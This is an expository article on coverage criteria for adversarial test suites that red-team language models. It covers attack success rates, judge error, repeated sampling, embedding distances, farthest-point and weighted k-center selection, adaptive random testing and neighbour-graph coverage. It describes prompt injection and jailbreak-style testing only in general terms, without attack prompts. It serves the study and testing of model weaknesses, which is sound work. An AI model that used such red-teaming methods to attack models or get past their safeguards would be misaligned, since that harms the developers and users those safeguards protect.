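# Coverage criteria for adversarial test suites for language models

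## What it means for an adversarial test suite to cover its input space

An adversarial test suite is a set of prompts meant to make a language model misbehave, for instance by giving dangerous instructions, revealing private data or obeying commands hidden in a web page. Developers and outside researchers run such suites to find a model's weaknesses before others do. The result is usually a count of bad responses, and a low count is reassuring only if the prompts were varied enough to expose the weaknesses that exist. A coverage criterion is a rule for measuring this variety by scoring how much of a defined space the suite reaches. Software engineers have studied such rules since the 1970s, and the idea is easiest to follow in their setting because an ordinary program comes with a list of things to cover.

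### Coverage in ordinary software

*Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019) defines code coverage as the degree to which a test suite exercises a software system. The simplest version is statement coverage, the fraction of a program's statements that at least one test executes. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) gives the example of a function with 18 statements that decodes text from web addresses. Three harmless-looking inputs execute 17 of the 18 (94%). They miss the statement that sets an error code, because none of them contains a malformed character. A single longer input that does contain one executes all 18, so one test can achieve higher coverage than three.

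Branch coverage is stricter than statement coverage because it counts the ways execution can go at each decision point. If the programmer forgets the line that copies ordinary characters, two inputs with no ordinary characters still execute every remaining statement. But they take only 7 of the 8 branches, missing the one where the forgotten line belonged.

A coverage score records what the tests executed, so a suite can reach full coverage and still miss faults. If someone types 6 instead of 16 in a multiplication, the result is still correct when the other factor is zero, and a test with a zero there will execute the faulty line and pass. Zhu, Hall and May, in their 1997 survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, say that someone must check the outputs for correctness, but that the coverage score does not depend on the result of that check. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020),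 engineers at Google, argue that the lines a suite misses are more informative than the percentage, since a reviewer can look at each one and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

None of this carries over directly to a language model. A neural network runs more or less the same code on every input, and what it does with the input depends on numbers it learned in training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the network's internal units. (Their response was to count the units instead, which started the family of criteria called neuron coverage.)

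Listing every input is also infeasible. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads) accepts about 10^94 different prompts of exactly twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, and many of the rest reword one another, but there is no agreed way to divide them into kinds. Anyone who wants a coverage score for prompts must therefore first choose their own definition of the input space. The score is a percentage of the space they defined, and looking through the uncovered parts, as a reviewer would with uncovered lines of code, reveals only gaps that the definition can express.

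### Prompts, failures and judges

The test suite is the set of prompts that testers actually run against the model, often selected from a larger candidate pool. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), for example, gathered more than 22,000 harmful prompts from existing datasets and kept a representative subset. Finished suites tend to be small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the commonly used ones at 100 to 500 prompts.

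A failure is a response that breaks the rule under test, as decided by a judge (a person, a trained classifier or another language model). Writing down the rule can be the hard part. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted to find prompts that made a model state falsehoods, and had people label 20,000 of its statements as true or false by common knowledge. They had to add a third label, "neither", and even then the two annotators for each statement agreed only 60.5% of the time.

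Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, or of responses to them, that count as failures, and the choice between prompts and responses matters a good deal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first method drew 392 responses for each harmful request and in effect succeeded if any of them was bad, while the second drew only one response. At a 1% chance of failure per response, 392 tries produce at least one failure 98% of the time, so the two scores measure different things.

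The judge distorts the rate as well. If the true rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of real failures caught) × α + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the failure rates measured with the judge are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless responses. Such differences in a judge's error rates are easy to produce. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a response could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by as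 much as 24 percentage points.

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a failure the next. A prompt's failure probability is the chance that one response to it, under fixed settings, is a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability and find many prompts for which it is above zero but below 0.01.

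This makes a pass weaker evidence than it looks. If a prompt has failure probability 0.1, five independent runs will all pass with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 runs, or 299 if the failure probability is 0.01. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the small model Qwen 2.5 7B failed at least once on 771 prompts of a safety benchmark after 5 runs each, and on 1,554 after 150 runs each. The share of unsafe responses rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%. Of the prompts that passed all of the first five runs, 16% failed later.

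Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts. Some of those changes come from an inconsistent judge, and the models were all small, so the exact figures should not be applied to larger systems. Still, a suite that runs a prompt once has tested it but has not shown that the model responds to it safely every time. Repeated runs also cost money, and a budget of 1,000 responses covers either 1,000 prompts once each or 200 prompts five times.

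### Measuring the distance between two prompts

Many coverage criteria depend on how similar two prompts are, and most of these criteria use embeddings to measure that similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces it has been trained so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Each list serves as the coordinates of a point, so similarity can be measured geometrically, for example by the distance between two points.

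A small model from the software library Sentence Transformers turns each of these harmless prompts into a list of 384 numbers: "The weather is lovely today.", "It's so sunny outside!" and "He drove to the stadium." Such lists are usually compared by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists seen as arrows from the origin. It is the sum of the lists' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The similarity is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the arrows' tips. The similarities below are from Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*; the distances are calculated from them, with every arrow scaled to length 1.

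| Pair | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather, sunny | 0.666 | 0.334 | 0.817 |
| weather, stadium | 0.105 | 0.895 | 1.338 |
| sunny, stadium | 0.141 | 0.859 | 1.311 |

The two remarks about the weather are the closest pair, although they share hardly any words. Cosine and Euclidean distance rank the pairs in the same order, as they always do when the vectors have equal length. When the lengths differ, the rankings can differ too. Measured from the point (3, 4), the point (6, 8) has cosine distance 0 and Euclidean distance 5, while (4, 3) has cosine distance 0.04 and Euclidean distance 1.41, so the nearest neighbour depends on the measure. These calculations don't involve the model under test, and only experiments can show whether prompts that lie close together also carry similar risk.

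### Three choices behind every score

Every coverage criterion, for code or for prompts, specifies how to represent a test, what counts as covering a part of the space, and how to add up the covered parts. Statement coverage represents a test by the lines it executes, counts a line as covered after one execution, and reports the fraction of lines covered.

For prompts, the representation may be an embedding, a category label, a pattern of activity inside the model, or a list of written requirements. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures coverage of the requirements in a prompt that specifies what a piece of software should do. In that paper, a test covers a requirement if a language model assigns the test a higher probability when the researchers direct the model's attention to that requirement.

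A covering rule includes an easily overlooked decision about whether a test must succeed as an attack to count. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six threat categories and counts one as covered when at least one prompt produces a detected failure in it. Under that rule, even a broad suite scores zero on a model that never fails, so a low score could reflect narrow testing or a robust model. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a study of prompt injection (attacks that plant instructions in material the model reads), instead classifies attacks by their design, because a weak model may fail at the user's task on its own and make an attack designed to leave the task intact look like one designed to disrupt it. Classifying by design describes the suite better than counting only successes,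 which describes what the suite found.

Distance-based rules also need a threshold, and how the distances are summarized can matter as much as the threshold. For example, a pool might contain five prompts whose embeddings fall on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a budget for selecting two. If a selected prompt covers everything within distance 1, the suites {1, 2} and {1, 10} each cover four of the five prompts, or 80%. But the largest distance from any prompt in the pool to its nearest selected prompt is 8 for the first suite and 2 for the second. If the threshold is raised to 2, the second suite's coverage rises to 100%, while the first's stays at 80%.

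A suite with fewer distinct attacks can score higher on average distance between prompts. *OpenRT* (2026) measures diversity as the mean cosine distance over all pairs of successful prompts, on the reasoning that a higher value means a broader range of attacks. If 100 successful prompts consist of two attacks in 50 wordings each, with distance 1 between the attacks and 0 between wordings of the same attack, the mean is 0.51. If they consist of ten attacks in ten wordings each, with distance 0.5 between any two attacks, the mean is only 0.45.

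### Measuring, selecting and steering

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and found three main uses for coverage. Testers measure a finished suite's coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. They also use coverage to select or order tests from a candidate pool, so they don't have to run and label everything. Finally, they use it to guide test generation, where a program uses the coverage score to choose which new inputs to keep and build on.

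A coverage criterion can be used to select prompts, steer a prompt generator, or measure a suite, and each use has different requirements. Selection happens before anyone has run the prompts, so a criterion that counts only successful attacks does not help unless someone can predict which attacks will succeed. Steering requires a score that takes little compute, since it is recalculated many times, and the generator will exploit any weakness in that score. Measurement requires a criterion that is somewhat independent of the one used to select the suite. A suite selected to maximise one criterion will score well on it by construction, so a high score is poor evidence that the suite is broad in any other sense.

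An automated attack generator steered without a coverage-like term can undergo mode collapse, the tendency to settle on a few kinds of attack. Casper and colleagues trained a prompt generator with one reward for toxic responses and another for prompts that lay far apart. When they dropped the second reward, the generator settled on repetitive prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", none of which drew a toxic response.

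### Why a high attack success rate is not coverage

A generator that settles on one successful attack is harder to catch than the collapsed generator, which failed visibly, because its attack success rate will be high. Suppose testers care about 20 attack techniques. One suite holds 100 wordings of a single technique, and 95 of them succeed. Another holds five prompts for each of the 20 techniques, and 30 succeed, spread over 12 techniques. The first suite has a much higher success rate, 95% compared with 30%, but it reveals only one weakness while the second reveals twelve. *AutoPI* (2026), another study of prompt injection, defines coverage as the fraction of techniques with at least one success, which would give these suites 5% and 60%. Because that fraction counts a technique only once, no matter how many successes use it, *AutoPI* also measures how much the sets of techniques used in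 any two successes differ. This measure is 0 when every success uses the same techniques. Some researchers report both success rate and diversity. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, reports the success rate with a word-based diversity score and embedding distances.

Near-duplicates are also common in suites that people wrote by hand or collected. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared all pairs of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. More than 45% had at least one near-identical partner, with a similarity of 0.95 or higher. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. AdvBench is an extreme case. In HarmBench, another standard set, 16% of prompts had a duplicate at the looser threshold.

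Repetition also makes the success rate less certain than it appears. Treating 150 prompts as independent trials, Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes give a 95% confidence interval of 0.417 to 0.583. If the prompts were 30 attacks in five wordings each, and the wordings of an attack always succeeded or failed together, the evidence would amount to 15 successes in 30 trials, and the interval would widen to about 0.31 to 0.69.

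## Farthest-point selection and the covering radius

A suite's covering radius is the measure that separated {1, 2} from {1, 10} in the earlier five-prompt example: the largest distance from any prompt in the candidate pool to its nearest selected prompt. Computer scientists know the task of making this number as small as possible as the k-center problem. Given a pool P, a distance d and a budget of k prompts, choose the suite C that minimises

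covering radius of C = max over p in P of ( min over c in C of d(p, c) ).

The inner minimum is the distance from a pool prompt p to the nearest selected prompt, and the outer maximum is the largest such distance in the pool. A radius of 0.3 means that every prompt in the pool is within 0.3 of a selected prompt. This gives no guarantee about prompts outside the pool or about how the model responds to any prompt.

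A pool of 1,000 prompts contains about 10^85 suites of 50, which is too many to try. The problem is NP-hard even for points in a plane, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In practice, people use a greedy approximation.

### Picking the farthest prompt each time

Farthest-point selection (also called farthest-first traversal) starts from any prompt in the pool, then repeatedly adds the prompt whose distance to its nearest selected prompt is largest. Gonzalez (1985), in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*, showed that selecting k prompts from a pool of n takes on the order of k × n steps. The program stores each prompt's distance to its nearest selected prompt. After each selection, it calculates every prompt's distance to the new one and keeps the smaller of the stored and new distances. Choosing 1,000 prompts from 100,000 takes about 100 million distance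 calculations.

Suppose the pool has eight prompts, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30 on a line, and the first pick is the prompt at 0. The table shows each prompt's distance to its nearest pick after every round.

| Picks so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 30 | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| 0, 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
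| 0, 30, 13 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 30, 13, 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The largest number in each row is the covering radius, and the prompt it belongs to is the next pick. Three greedy picks give a radius of 3, while the best possible suite of three, for example {1, 11, 30}, has a radius of 2. Four greedy picks give a radius of 2, while {1, 10, 12, 30} has a radius of 1.

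The result depends on the first pick. Starting from 12, the next two picks are 30 and 0, and the radius is 2, which is optimal. *DynaSchedBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that schedule work, starts with the problem that has the highest difficulty score. For any first pick, the later picks come in a fixed order and a larger budget only extends the list, so a tester can run the prompts in that order and stop when the money runs out.

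### Why the radius is at most twice the optimum

In the example, the greedy radius was never more than double the best possible one. This holds for every pool and starting point, provided the distance obeys the triangle inequality (going from a to b by way of c is never shorter than going directly). Gonzalez proved it for a slightly different quantity, the largest distance between two members of the same cluster. *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following version for the covering radius.

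Suppose the algorithm picks k prompts with covering radius r, and let x be a pool prompt at distance r from its nearest pick. Then any two picks are at least r apart. When the algorithm chose the later of the two, x was also available and was at least r from every earlier pick. The algorithm always chooses a prompt farthest from its existing picks, so the prompt it chose was at least as far from them as x was.

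The k picks and x are therefore k + 1 prompts, all at least r from one another. Let OPT be the covering radius of an optimal suite of k prompts. Each of the k + 1 prompts lies within OPT of some member of the optimal suite, and since that suite has only k members, at least two of the prompts lie within OPT of the same member. By the triangle inequality, those two are at most 2 × OPT apart. They are also at least r apart, so r ≤ 2 × OPT.

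In the example with three picks, the four prompts are 0, 30, 13 and 10, and the closest two are 3 apart. For any suite of three, two of the four must share a nearest prompt in the suite, so the radius is at least 1.5. A tester can do the same calculation on a real pool without knowing the optimum. If farthest-point selection ends with a radius of 0.8, no suite of that size has a radius below 0.4, and if 0.4 is still too coarse, the tester needs a larger suite. The selected prompts are also at least r apart, so farthest-point selection does not pick near-duplicates until the radius is tiny.

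No efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently intractable problems has efficient solutions. Results on individual pools can be much better than the guarantee.

The triangle inequality condition matters for prompts because cosine distance violates it. Three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have cosine distances of 0.29 between neighbours and 1 between the outer two, which is more than the two smaller distances combined. Euclidean distance obeys the inequality and, for vectors of equal length, ranks pairs in the same order as cosine distance, so farthest-point selection makes the same picks with either measure. The Euclidean radius is then within a factor of 2 of the optimum. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the square of Euclidean distance, so the cosine radius is within a factor of 4.

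### The pull of outliers

If the budget in the eight-prompt example is only two, the picks are 0 and 30. Half the suite goes to a single odd prompt, while the four prompts from 10 to 13 have nothing within 10 of them. It's tempting to blame the greedy algorithm for this, but the objective is responsible. The optimal pair, {10, 30} with a radius of 10, contains the outlier too, because any suite that leaves it out has a radius of at least 17. A tester who minimised the average distance instead would choose {1, 12}, with an average of 3, and would leave the prompt at 30 a distance of 18 from anything in the suite. (Selection on a neighbour graph treats the same outlier differently again.)

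Which of these is preferable depends on what the prompt at 30 is. If it is an unusual attack that nobody has thought to test, the suite should include it, but it could also be a garbled file or a request in the wrong format. Farthest-point selection doesn't distinguish between these cases and will pick both early, so a pool of scraped or machine-generated prompts needs cleaning first.

The maximum is the right summary when the worst-covered point determines the damage. Fuchs, Kalinke and Klein (2026), in *QDSB*, use farthest-point selection to choose representative points for training a generative model. They prove that the error from using representatives stays within a bound that depends on the covering radius, so they want the points to cover the data's whole extent and not only its dense regions. They also warn that in high dimension a small radius may require very many points. No comparable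 theorem links a test suite's covering radius to the number of failures it misses, and any such link has to come from an assumption about where failures lie.

### Thinning a large pool first

Pools of machine-generated prompts can contain hundreds of thousands or millions of prompts. At that size even k × n calculations are slow, especially since the picks must be made one at a time. Wilson therefore thins the pool before selecting. A single pass through the pool keeps a prompt only if it is more than δ away from every prompt kept so far, so every discarded prompt is within δ of a kept one. Farthest-point selection then runs only on the kept prompts.

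The resulting radius, measured on the full pool, is at most 2 × OPT + δ. The first term comes from the argument above, which still holds when the selection runs on part of the pool because the k + 1 well-separated prompts belong to the full pool, which the optimal suite has to cover. The second term accounts for discarded prompts, each of which may be up to δ farther from the suite than the kept prompt that represents it.

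With δ = 1, thinning the eight-prompt pool leaves 0, 2, 10, 12 and 30. Starting from 0, the next picks are 30 and 12, and the radius on the full pool is 2. This is smaller than the 3 obtained without thinning, because thinning had already removed the badly placed prompt at 13. Usually, thinning makes the radius slightly larger. Wilson tried it on two datasets, of five million and one million points (neither of them text), with δ set so that about 2% of the points remained. Selection ran about 50 times faster, and the covering radius grew by between 2.7% and 10.7%. The speed-up doesn't account for the time spent thinning, and Wilson leaves a fast way of thinning in high dimension as an open problem.

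### Adaptive random testing

The case for expecting a well-spread suite to find more failures comes from older work in software engineering. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) summarises a family of methods that spread out random tests. In each round, the original method generates a few random candidates, runs the one whose nearest previous test is farthest away, and discards the rest. This is farthest-point selection from a small random sample instead of the whole pool, which suits programs with too many possible inputs to list. It also makes outliers less likely to be chosen, since an extreme input must first appear among the candidates.

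The method assumes that failing inputs form contiguous regions. If a program fails on one input, it will probably fail on similar ones, and an input close to several that passed will probably pass. Chen and colleagues cite several studies of numerical programs in support, including one of control functions for nuclear reactors in which virtually every fault caused failures in a single connected "blob" of inputs. The regions can be compact blocks or long thin strips. When failing inputs are scattered points, spreading the tests gives little advantage, but Chen and colleagues report that this pattern seems much less common.

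On 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, adaptive random testing mostly needed 30–50% fewer tests on average than random testing to reach the first failure. No method that relies only on the failing inputs being contiguous can reduce the number of tests by more than 50%. To see why, suppose that the failing inputs form one interval covering 1% of the range, and that the tester knows its length but not its position. Random testing needs 100 tests on average. The best strategy is to run 100 evenly spaced inputs in any order. Exactly one of them falls in the interval, and reaching it takes 50.5 tests on average. To do better, the tester needs information about where failures are likely to be.

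Chen and colleagues state that the distance must estimate how likely two inputs are to fail together. If it is unrelated to failure, the method is only a slower kind of random testing. Ordinary distance often works for numbers, but choosing a distance for text is much harder. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), which covers 140 papers, gives the example of a program that checks dates. Compared with "2019-01-31", the string "2019-01-3X" differs in one character and "1998-12-24" differs in eight. A distance that counts differing characters therefore treats the malformed date as nearly a repeat, although it is the only one of the three likely to make the program behave differently.

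According to the same survey, the method does better when the failure rate is low, failure regions are few and compact, and inputs have few dimensions. Of 73 papers that ran simulations with numerical inputs, 96% used two dimensions, and no single number of dimensions above four was used in more than four papers. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which changes how distances behave, so these simulations are weak evidence about how well the method works on prompts.

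### The objection from cost, and the replies

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that the method's apparent success was an illusion. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial faults, and counted the time spent calculating distances, which most earlier papers had left out. Their best-known example is a small program that classifies triangles, with a fault that about 1 in 66,000 random inputs exposes. Random testing found the fault in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes. The number of tests the two methods used did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

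The method is slow because it compares every new candidate with every earlier test, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tests. Even on the generous assumption that it halves the number of tests, it would still need about 33,000 for this fault. With ten candidates per round, it would make roughly 5.5 billion distance calculations to save 33,000 runs of the program. Each saved run therefore requires about 165,000 distance calculations, and the method saves time only if a run takes longer than those calculations, which is not the case for a program that finishes in microseconds.

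Selection time matters less for language models because each test takes longer. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, assumes about 5 seconds to generate and execute one test. At the same ratio, the method would break even as long as one distance calculation took less than 30 microseconds, and a computer can compare two embeddings of a few hundred numbers faster than that. The suites are also far smaller. Selecting 500 tests with ten candidates for each takes about 1.25 million calculations. If a person has to read the responses, selection adds very little to the total time.

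Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024) tested this reply in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*. They replaced the pairwise distances with a running count of the short character sequences in earlier tests, and picked the candidate that made the counts most varied, so computation grew only in proportion to the number of tests. Their first target was a palindrome checker with a fault that about 1 in 1,000 inputs exposes. Random testing found the fault in 0.10 seconds and their method in 0.46, although their method needed only about a sixth as many tests. When they added a 10-millisecond delay to each run, random testing took 13.5 seconds and their method 3.3. They also tested six web applications, where a run takes seconds. On average, the number of parts of an application that only their method reached was four times the number that only random testing reached, but random testing did at least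 as well on the two simplest applications. Others have reduced the computation by settling for an approximate nearest neighbour, as in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023).

Arcuri and Briand also complained that the favourable evidence came from simulations or from programs with unrealistically high failure rates. When they fixed the suite at a small size, which is how most people test language models, the method was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. Bertrand Meyer, whose group had developed a version of the method for object-oriented programs, replied in a blog post, *Testing insights* (Meyer, 2011). He accepted that total time is what counts, and that his group's version had found its first fault after fewer tests but had taken 1.6 times as long to do so. But he rejected conclusions drawn from artificial faults, which in his experience resemble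 typing mistakes more than errors of reasoning. His group had worked with real faults in delivered software.

This part of the dispute is not really settled. According to the 2020 survey, more than 55 studies had used artificial faults by the end of 2017, and only 12 had found real ones. The objection about computing time doesn't apply when tests are slow to run, but that doesn't show whether a language model's failures form regions.

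### A trial on 46 ordinary tasks

Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, applied the method to language models. They took 46 prompt templates from two public collections. Each template is a fixed instruction with a slot for varying input, and the tasks include counting objects in a description, following directions and classifying product reviews. A failure was a wrong answer, and none of the tasks was an attempt to make the model misbehave. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each template had a pool of up to 100 or up to 1,000 inputs, and the researchers tested how early each selection method reached the inputs that the model got wrong.

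The average percentage of failure detection is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures found against the share of tests run. It ranges from 0 to 100, and a random order scores about 50. With ten tests and two failures, a method that runs the failing inputs first and third scores 85, while one that runs them fifth and sixth scores 50.

The researchers compared several distances. One was the cosine distance between sentence embeddings, which is meant to reflect meaning. Another, the normalized compression distance, uses an ordinary file compressor and reflects shared wording and structure. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of the two texts joined together, then

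distance(x, y) = ( C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y) ) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 130 bytes together have a distance of 0.25. If they instead compress to 210 bytes together, saving almost nothing, the distance is 0.92.

With compression distance, the score was on average 7.24% higher in relative terms than with random selection, a statistically significant improvement. The average score over the 46 tasks rose from about 49.9 to about 53.5, so in a pool of 100 tests, a typical failure turns up around test 47 instead of test 51. The gain varied widely between tasks.

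| Task | Compression distance | Sentence embeddings | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Ordering adjectives | 64.6 | 36.5 | 48.8 |
| Counting objects | 60.3 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | 40.1 | 34.5 | 48.6 |
| Classifying Amazon reviews | 45.9 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Classifying encyclopedia entries | 51.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |

Sentence embeddings did worse than random selection on 17 of the 46 tasks and showed no significant improvement over it overall. Compression distance also did worse than random on 17 tasks, though mostly by small margins, and it was better overall because it did so well on a few of the others.

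The score of 26.1 for counting objects is an average over 100 repetitions, so it is too far below 50 to be due to chance. Selecting by distance leaves inputs that closely resemble those already selected until last, so a score this low suggests that the model's mistakes were concentrated among inputs that the embedding placed close together. Yoon and colleagues think that embeddings represent the inputs of such tasks poorly. That seems plausible, since two descriptions can mention similar things but differ in how hard those things are to count. Embeddings did best in the two classification tasks, where the answer depends on what the text is about.

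The researchers also tried ignoring failing tests when measuring distance, so the method still moved away from inputs the model had handled correctly but could select inputs close to a failure. With compression distance, this improved the score on 32 of the 46 tasks, by 0.96% on average. This variant suits a developer who wants several examples of the same mistake to help diagnose it. It is worse for breadth, which the score does not capture because the tenth instance of a mistake counts as much as the first.

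Choosing 500 inputs out of 1,000 took only 67 seconds with compression distance and 44 seconds with embeddings. Running those 500 inputs at 5 seconds per test would take about 42 minutes. A related method, which compresses the whole set together instead of comparing pairs, achieved a similar average gain (7.0%) but took 1,648 seconds.

These results may not apply to attacks, but they cast doubt on the assumption that embedding distance is the right choice simply because embeddings capture meaning. A tester with even a few hundred labelled responses could check which distance makes farthest-point selection find failures earlier.

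### Weighting the distance by disagreement

Adaptive random testing may be limited because it uses no information about where failures are. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) uses such information to search for weak points in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Language models wrote more than 410,000 user requests, each of which forces a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving honest business advice. Twelve models answered every request, and another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. A request's disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for whichever value divides the models more.

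Many of the requests were variations on one another, so the researchers used a weighted form of the k-center problem to thin them out. In its standard form, the aim is to choose the suite C that minimises

weighted radius of C = max over p in P of ( w(p) × min over c in C of d(p, c) ),

where w(p) is the weight of prompt p, here its disagreement score. (The paper's appendix prints a maximisation and attaches the weight to the selected prompt, which must be a slip.) Leaving a gap around a prompt with a high weight is expensive, so the suite ends up denser where the models disagree.

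In the eight-prompt pool, suppose that every prompt has weight 1 except the outlier at 30, which has weight 0.2 because the models nearly agree on it. Starting from 0, the weighted distance is 6 for the outlier and 13 for the prompt at 13, so a greedy rule now picks 13 second. It picks the outlier third, because the outlier's weighted distance is then 3.4, compared with 3 for the prompt at 10. The lower weight delays the outlier's selection but does not prevent it, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' aim. They say they preferred k-center to other clustering objectives because it keeps unusual scenarios. For the weighted problem they used a 1990 greedy algorithm by Wang and Cheng, which retains the factor-of-2 guarantee.

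Some evidence supports weighting by disagreement. The researchers had three language models judge, by vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. The judges faulted all five models on 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, and on 5.1% of a sample of 1,000 requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, and the comparison tests only the weight, so it doesn't show how much the distances contributed.

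The weight also requires model responses, which plain farthest-point selection does not. Twelve models had to answer every request before the selection could begin, producing nearly five million responses. The selection therefore reduces only the amount of material to analyse afterwards, which was its purpose. A tester who wants to avoid running the whole pool would need a weight that is available in advance.

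Zhang and colleagues stopped selecting prompts when the next pick came too close to an existing one, rather than at a fixed number. For the weighted version the threshold was 0.8, so a request with a disagreement score of 2 needed a gap of only 0.4, while one with a score of 1 needed a gap of 0.8. For the unweighted version they chose 0.4 after reading pairs of requests at various distances. In one pair at 0.6, a manager asked how to tell a team about poor quarterly results, and a founder asked whether to tell employees that the money was running out. In a pair at 0.4, both requests came from parents who had two young children and were considering a start-up job with 70- to 80-hour weeks. The researchers judged that even pairs this close could draw different behaviour from a model, and the 0.4 threshold left about 300,000 of the requests.

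## Coverage on a neighbour graph

In the eight-prompt pool, farthest-point selection used one of its two picks on the lone prompt at 30, because its objective depends only on the worst-covered prompt. Other criteria count how many prompts in the pool are close to at least one prompt in the suite. They treat the pool as a neighbour graph, with a node for each prompt and a link between any two prompts that count as close.

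*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes the two usual ways to decide which prompts count as close. A δ-graph links two prompts if they are within a chosen distance δ of each other. A k-nearest-neighbour graph links each prompt to the k prompts closest to it, however far away they are. Prompt A can be among the k nearest neighbours of prompt B without B being among those of A, so the tester must also decide whether to link two prompts when either is a neighbour of the other or only when both are.

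With δ = 2, the pool at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30 splits into a group of three, a group of four and an isolated prompt at 30. With k = 2 and one-sided links allowed, the prompt at 30 is linked to its two nearest neighbours, 13 and 12, although they are 17 and 18 away. The prompts at 10 and 13 are only 3 apart but are not linked, because each has two closer neighbours. If links must be mutual, the prompt at 30 is isolated again, because it is not among the two nearest neighbours of either 12 or 13.

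A δ-graph has many links in dense regions and few or none in sparse ones, while a nearest-neighbour graph has a similar number almost everywhere but lets their length vary. For coverage, a tester usually wants the δ-graph's fixed limit on link length, because on the one-sided nearest-neighbour graph, running the prompt at 12 would count as covering the one at 30.

A δ-graph is hard to tune. Pranjić, Koloski and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts*, built δ-graphs and nearest-neighbour graphs from embeddings of 7,532 newsgroup posts. The smallest δ that joined all the posts into one network was a cosine distance of 0.77, which produced about a million links, or 268 per post. Raising δ by 5% added another 600,000 links. The nearest-neighbour graph became a single network at k = 5, with fewer than 8 links per post.

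### Covering as many prompts as possible

A suite's coverage on a neighbour graph is the share of pool prompts that are in the suite or linked to one of its members. For a δ-graph,

coverage of C = (number of p in P with min over c in C of d(p, c) ≤ δ) / (number of prompts in P).

The minimum is the same one that appears in the covering radius. Coverage reaches 100% exactly when the covering radius is δ or less.

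Finding the suite of k prompts with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so the standard method is greedy. It first picks the prompt that covers the most prompts (counting itself), then repeatedly picks the one that adds the most prompts not yet covered. With δ = 2, the prompts at 11 and 12 each cover four. If the algorithm picks 12, the prompts at 0, 1 and 2 would each add three more, so it could pick 1 next. The suite {1, 12} covers 7 of the 8 prompts, all but the outlier, while the farthest-first pair {0, 30} covers only 4.

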